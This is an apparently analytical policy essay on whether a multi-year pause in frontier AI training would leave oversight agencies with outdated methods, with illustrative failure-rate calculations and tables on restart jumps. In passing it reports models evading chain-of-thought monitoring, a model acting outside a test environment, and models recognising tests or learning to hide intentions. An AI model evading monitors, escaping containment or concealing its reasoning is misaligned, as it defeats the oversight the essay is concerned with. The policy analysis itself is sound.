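| Compute thresholds | Much progress now comes from outside pretraining | Large training runs are still visible | Compare the threshold with measured ability |
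| Reading a model's reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better in some tests | It helped with GPT-5 | Plant known misbehaviour and see whether monitors catch it |
| Statistics | Few failures to measure near a test's ceiling | One measure for models from 2019 to 2026 | Little |
| Access procedures | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence | A questionnaire reused across OpenAI models | Renew the agreements, or rely on legal rights |
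| Secure facilities | Mythos 5 acted outside a test | Staff can repair and reuse them | Test the barriers with the new model |
| Legal powers | The 2021 draft had no place for general-purpose models | Most of its structure survived | Update definitions |
| Judgement of evidence | It often relies on trends that a freeze would break | METR's caution about GPT-5.6 Sol | Practise on the new model before ruling on it |

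People who abandon a test after one generation of systems rarely publish an account of it, so the examples probably make methods seem to transfer better than they do.

### If a quarter of methods fail each time

In an online discussion about what a pause of several years would achieve, one participant suggested that a safety method might have, say, a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models. Researchers would then need frontier models to check that their work still applied. Without those models, researchers might be like engineers trying to make a modern jet engine more reliable with only 1940s propeller planes to work on.

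If failures are independent, the chance that a method survives n generations is 0.75ⁿ. That gives 75 percent after one generation, 56 percent after two, 42 percent after three and 32 percent after four. An agency that came out of a freeze four generations behind would lose about two-thirds of its methods.

But nobody measured the 25 percent loss rate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the rate were 10 percent per generation, 66 percent of methods would survive four generations, compared with only 6 percent if it were 50 percent.

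Failures are probably not independent from one generation of systems to the next. Suppose half of an agency's methods never fail, as may be nearly true of basic statistics, and each of the others has a 50 percent chance of failing at every generation. A quarter of all the methods fail at the first generation. After four generations, 53 percent survive, compared with 32 percent if every method had a 25 percent chance of failing each time. More survive because most of the fragile methods fail early, leaving mainly the ones that last.

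Correlated failures can also make an agency more likely to lose all its methods. An agency with four independent methods for detecting deception, each with a 32 percent chance of surviving four generations, would have a 78 percent chance of keeping at least one. If all four assume that the model doesn't recognise a test, they may fail together, which would reduce that chance to 32 percent. An agency could use a freeze to find methods that rely on different assumptions.

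It could also measure the rate instead of assuming it. Teams would develop 20 methods using only models from 2023, try them on models from 2024, and then do the same with each later pair of generations. Three comparisons would give 60 results. If 15 of those were failures, the estimated rate would be 25 percent, with a margin of about 11 percentage points, or more if the failures were related. Staff who remembered the later models might choose methods they already knew would work, so outsiders or new recruits should do some of the development.

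Another participant in the discussion wanted more than a known failure rate, and thought a pause should be used to find methods that people can trust in advance, along with a reliable way to notice when those methods stop working. That would be much better than a 75 percent method, but nobody has shown how to do it.

### The jump when training resumes

If chips and training methods keep improving during a freeze, the first system trained afterward might be much more than one generation ahead of the last one trained before it. This is the compute overhang argument from the 2023 debate over pausing AI, extended to include better training methods.

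If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, better methods would increase effective compute eightfold over a two-year freeze. If the computing power available to developers also doubles each year, that would add a factor of four, and a developer could then train a model with 32 times the effective compute. If one generation represents about a threefold increase, that is roughly three generations at once. Only the eight-month figure comes from published research, and methods might improve more slowly when nobody can try them on large models.

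How much progress builds up unseen by officials depends on the design of the freeze. A limit on capability would hide the gains from both better methods and more computing power. Under a fixed limit on training compute, officials would see better methods at work in models below the limit, and only the gains from extra computing power would build up unseen.

| What stops for two years | What builds up out of officials' sight | Size of the jump | Methods that survive it at 25% failure |
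|---|---|---|---|
| Training of more capable models | Better methods (×8) and more computing power (×4) | About three generations | 42% |
| Training above a fixed amount of compute | More computing power (×4) | About one generation | 75% |
| Training of more capable models, and growth in computing power | Better methods (×8) | About two generations | 56% |
| The same, and research on better methods | Nothing, if everyone complies | None until someone trains the next model | All, until then |

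A compute limit would therefore leave officials better prepared than a capability limit with the same gaps, but only because AI would keep advancing during the freeze. Officials would have to keep up with about two generations of new models in that time.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky warned that a temporary ban on only large training runs might end in "extraordinarily fast progress", with a more intense race between countries. He preferred a wider pause that would end only when developers could advance some distance further at negligible risk.

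The jump could be larger if AI systems do much of the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that gives spending and other inputs a bigger role. If methods improved twice as fast during a freeze, the gain from them would reach a factor of 64 after two years. With four times the computing power, the jump would be about five generations, and only 24 percent of methods would survive it.

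Some of the jump in capability between public models and later systems would already have happened when the freeze began. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all better than any the public had seen. Officials who knew only the public models would start the freeze unfamiliar with the most capable systems that already existed.

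### Two rates of obsolescence

Supporters of a freeze can reply that overseeing ongoing development also trains people on systems that developers soon replace. The comparison should be between how fast expertise goes out of date as new models keep arriving and how much of it goes out of date at once when a freeze ends.

How many of an agency's methods still work after a freeze depends on how far AI systems jump when it ends. In this example, again with invented numbers, an agency starts with 20 working methods. Without a freeze, a new generation of systems arrives every six months and makes a quarter of the methods obsolete, and the staff then add ten. After two years and four generations, the agency has about 34. In a two-year freeze, the staff add methods at the same rate but lose none, so they have 60 when it ends. A jump of one generation then leaves them with 45, a jump of two with 34,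 and a jump of three with 25.

In this example, a freeze helps if the jump is one generation, makes no difference if it is two, and hurts if it is three. If staff worked 50% faster without launches to deal with, they would have 80 methods at the end of the freeze, and even a three-generation jump would leave them with 34. The result depends on how much the extra time helps and how large a jump the designers of the freeze allow.

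Faster progress makes live oversight look worse. If a new generation arrived every three months and staff could add only five methods in between, the agency would never get beyond 20 methods. Rodriguez describes this pressure at Anthropic, where each faster round of development leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next. METR already can't keep up with every release. It warned on its tracker that limited capacity might force it to skip some, and the list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But fast progress would also enlarge the jump after a leaky freeze, so it is mainly an argument for a freeze that covers chips and methods.

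An agency that oversees AI while development continues finds out which of its methods fail on each new generation of systems, an advantage the calculation leaves out. If only 25 of an agency's 60 methods still work when a freeze ends, the agency does not know which 25, and its first decision may rely on methods that no longer work.

### Restart terms that would preserve fit

The most useful condition for restarting development would limit the first new model to about one generation beyond the last, which supporters of small steps would want anyway. If legislators could not stop chips and methods from improving, the agency could at least estimate every few months how large a jump in capability those improvements had made possible. Its staff would then know how much harder their tests needed to be.

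Before the restart, the agency should rehearse on a model that its testers have not seen. Models that companies had finished but not released when the freeze began would be ideal. The agency could give some staff early access but keep at least one model from the rest, who would try their methods on it near the end of the freeze. Any failures would show what to repair. The agency would need a legal right of access to the companies' models.

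The law should let officials change a compute threshold quickly and should cover agents and other systems built around a model. The terms for restarting development could forbid developers to train a model on its chain of thought in ways that teach it to hide its intentions. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding such training. The rule would not guarantee honest reasoning, but without it officials might lose one of their few ways to see why a model did something.

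Finally, officials would need time between the first new model and the first decision about it. METR says that measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks when the tasks still work. When the tasks had become too easy, just over six months passed between METR's warning and the introduction of longer ones. The 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested would probably be enough to find out which methods had failed, but not to replace all of them.
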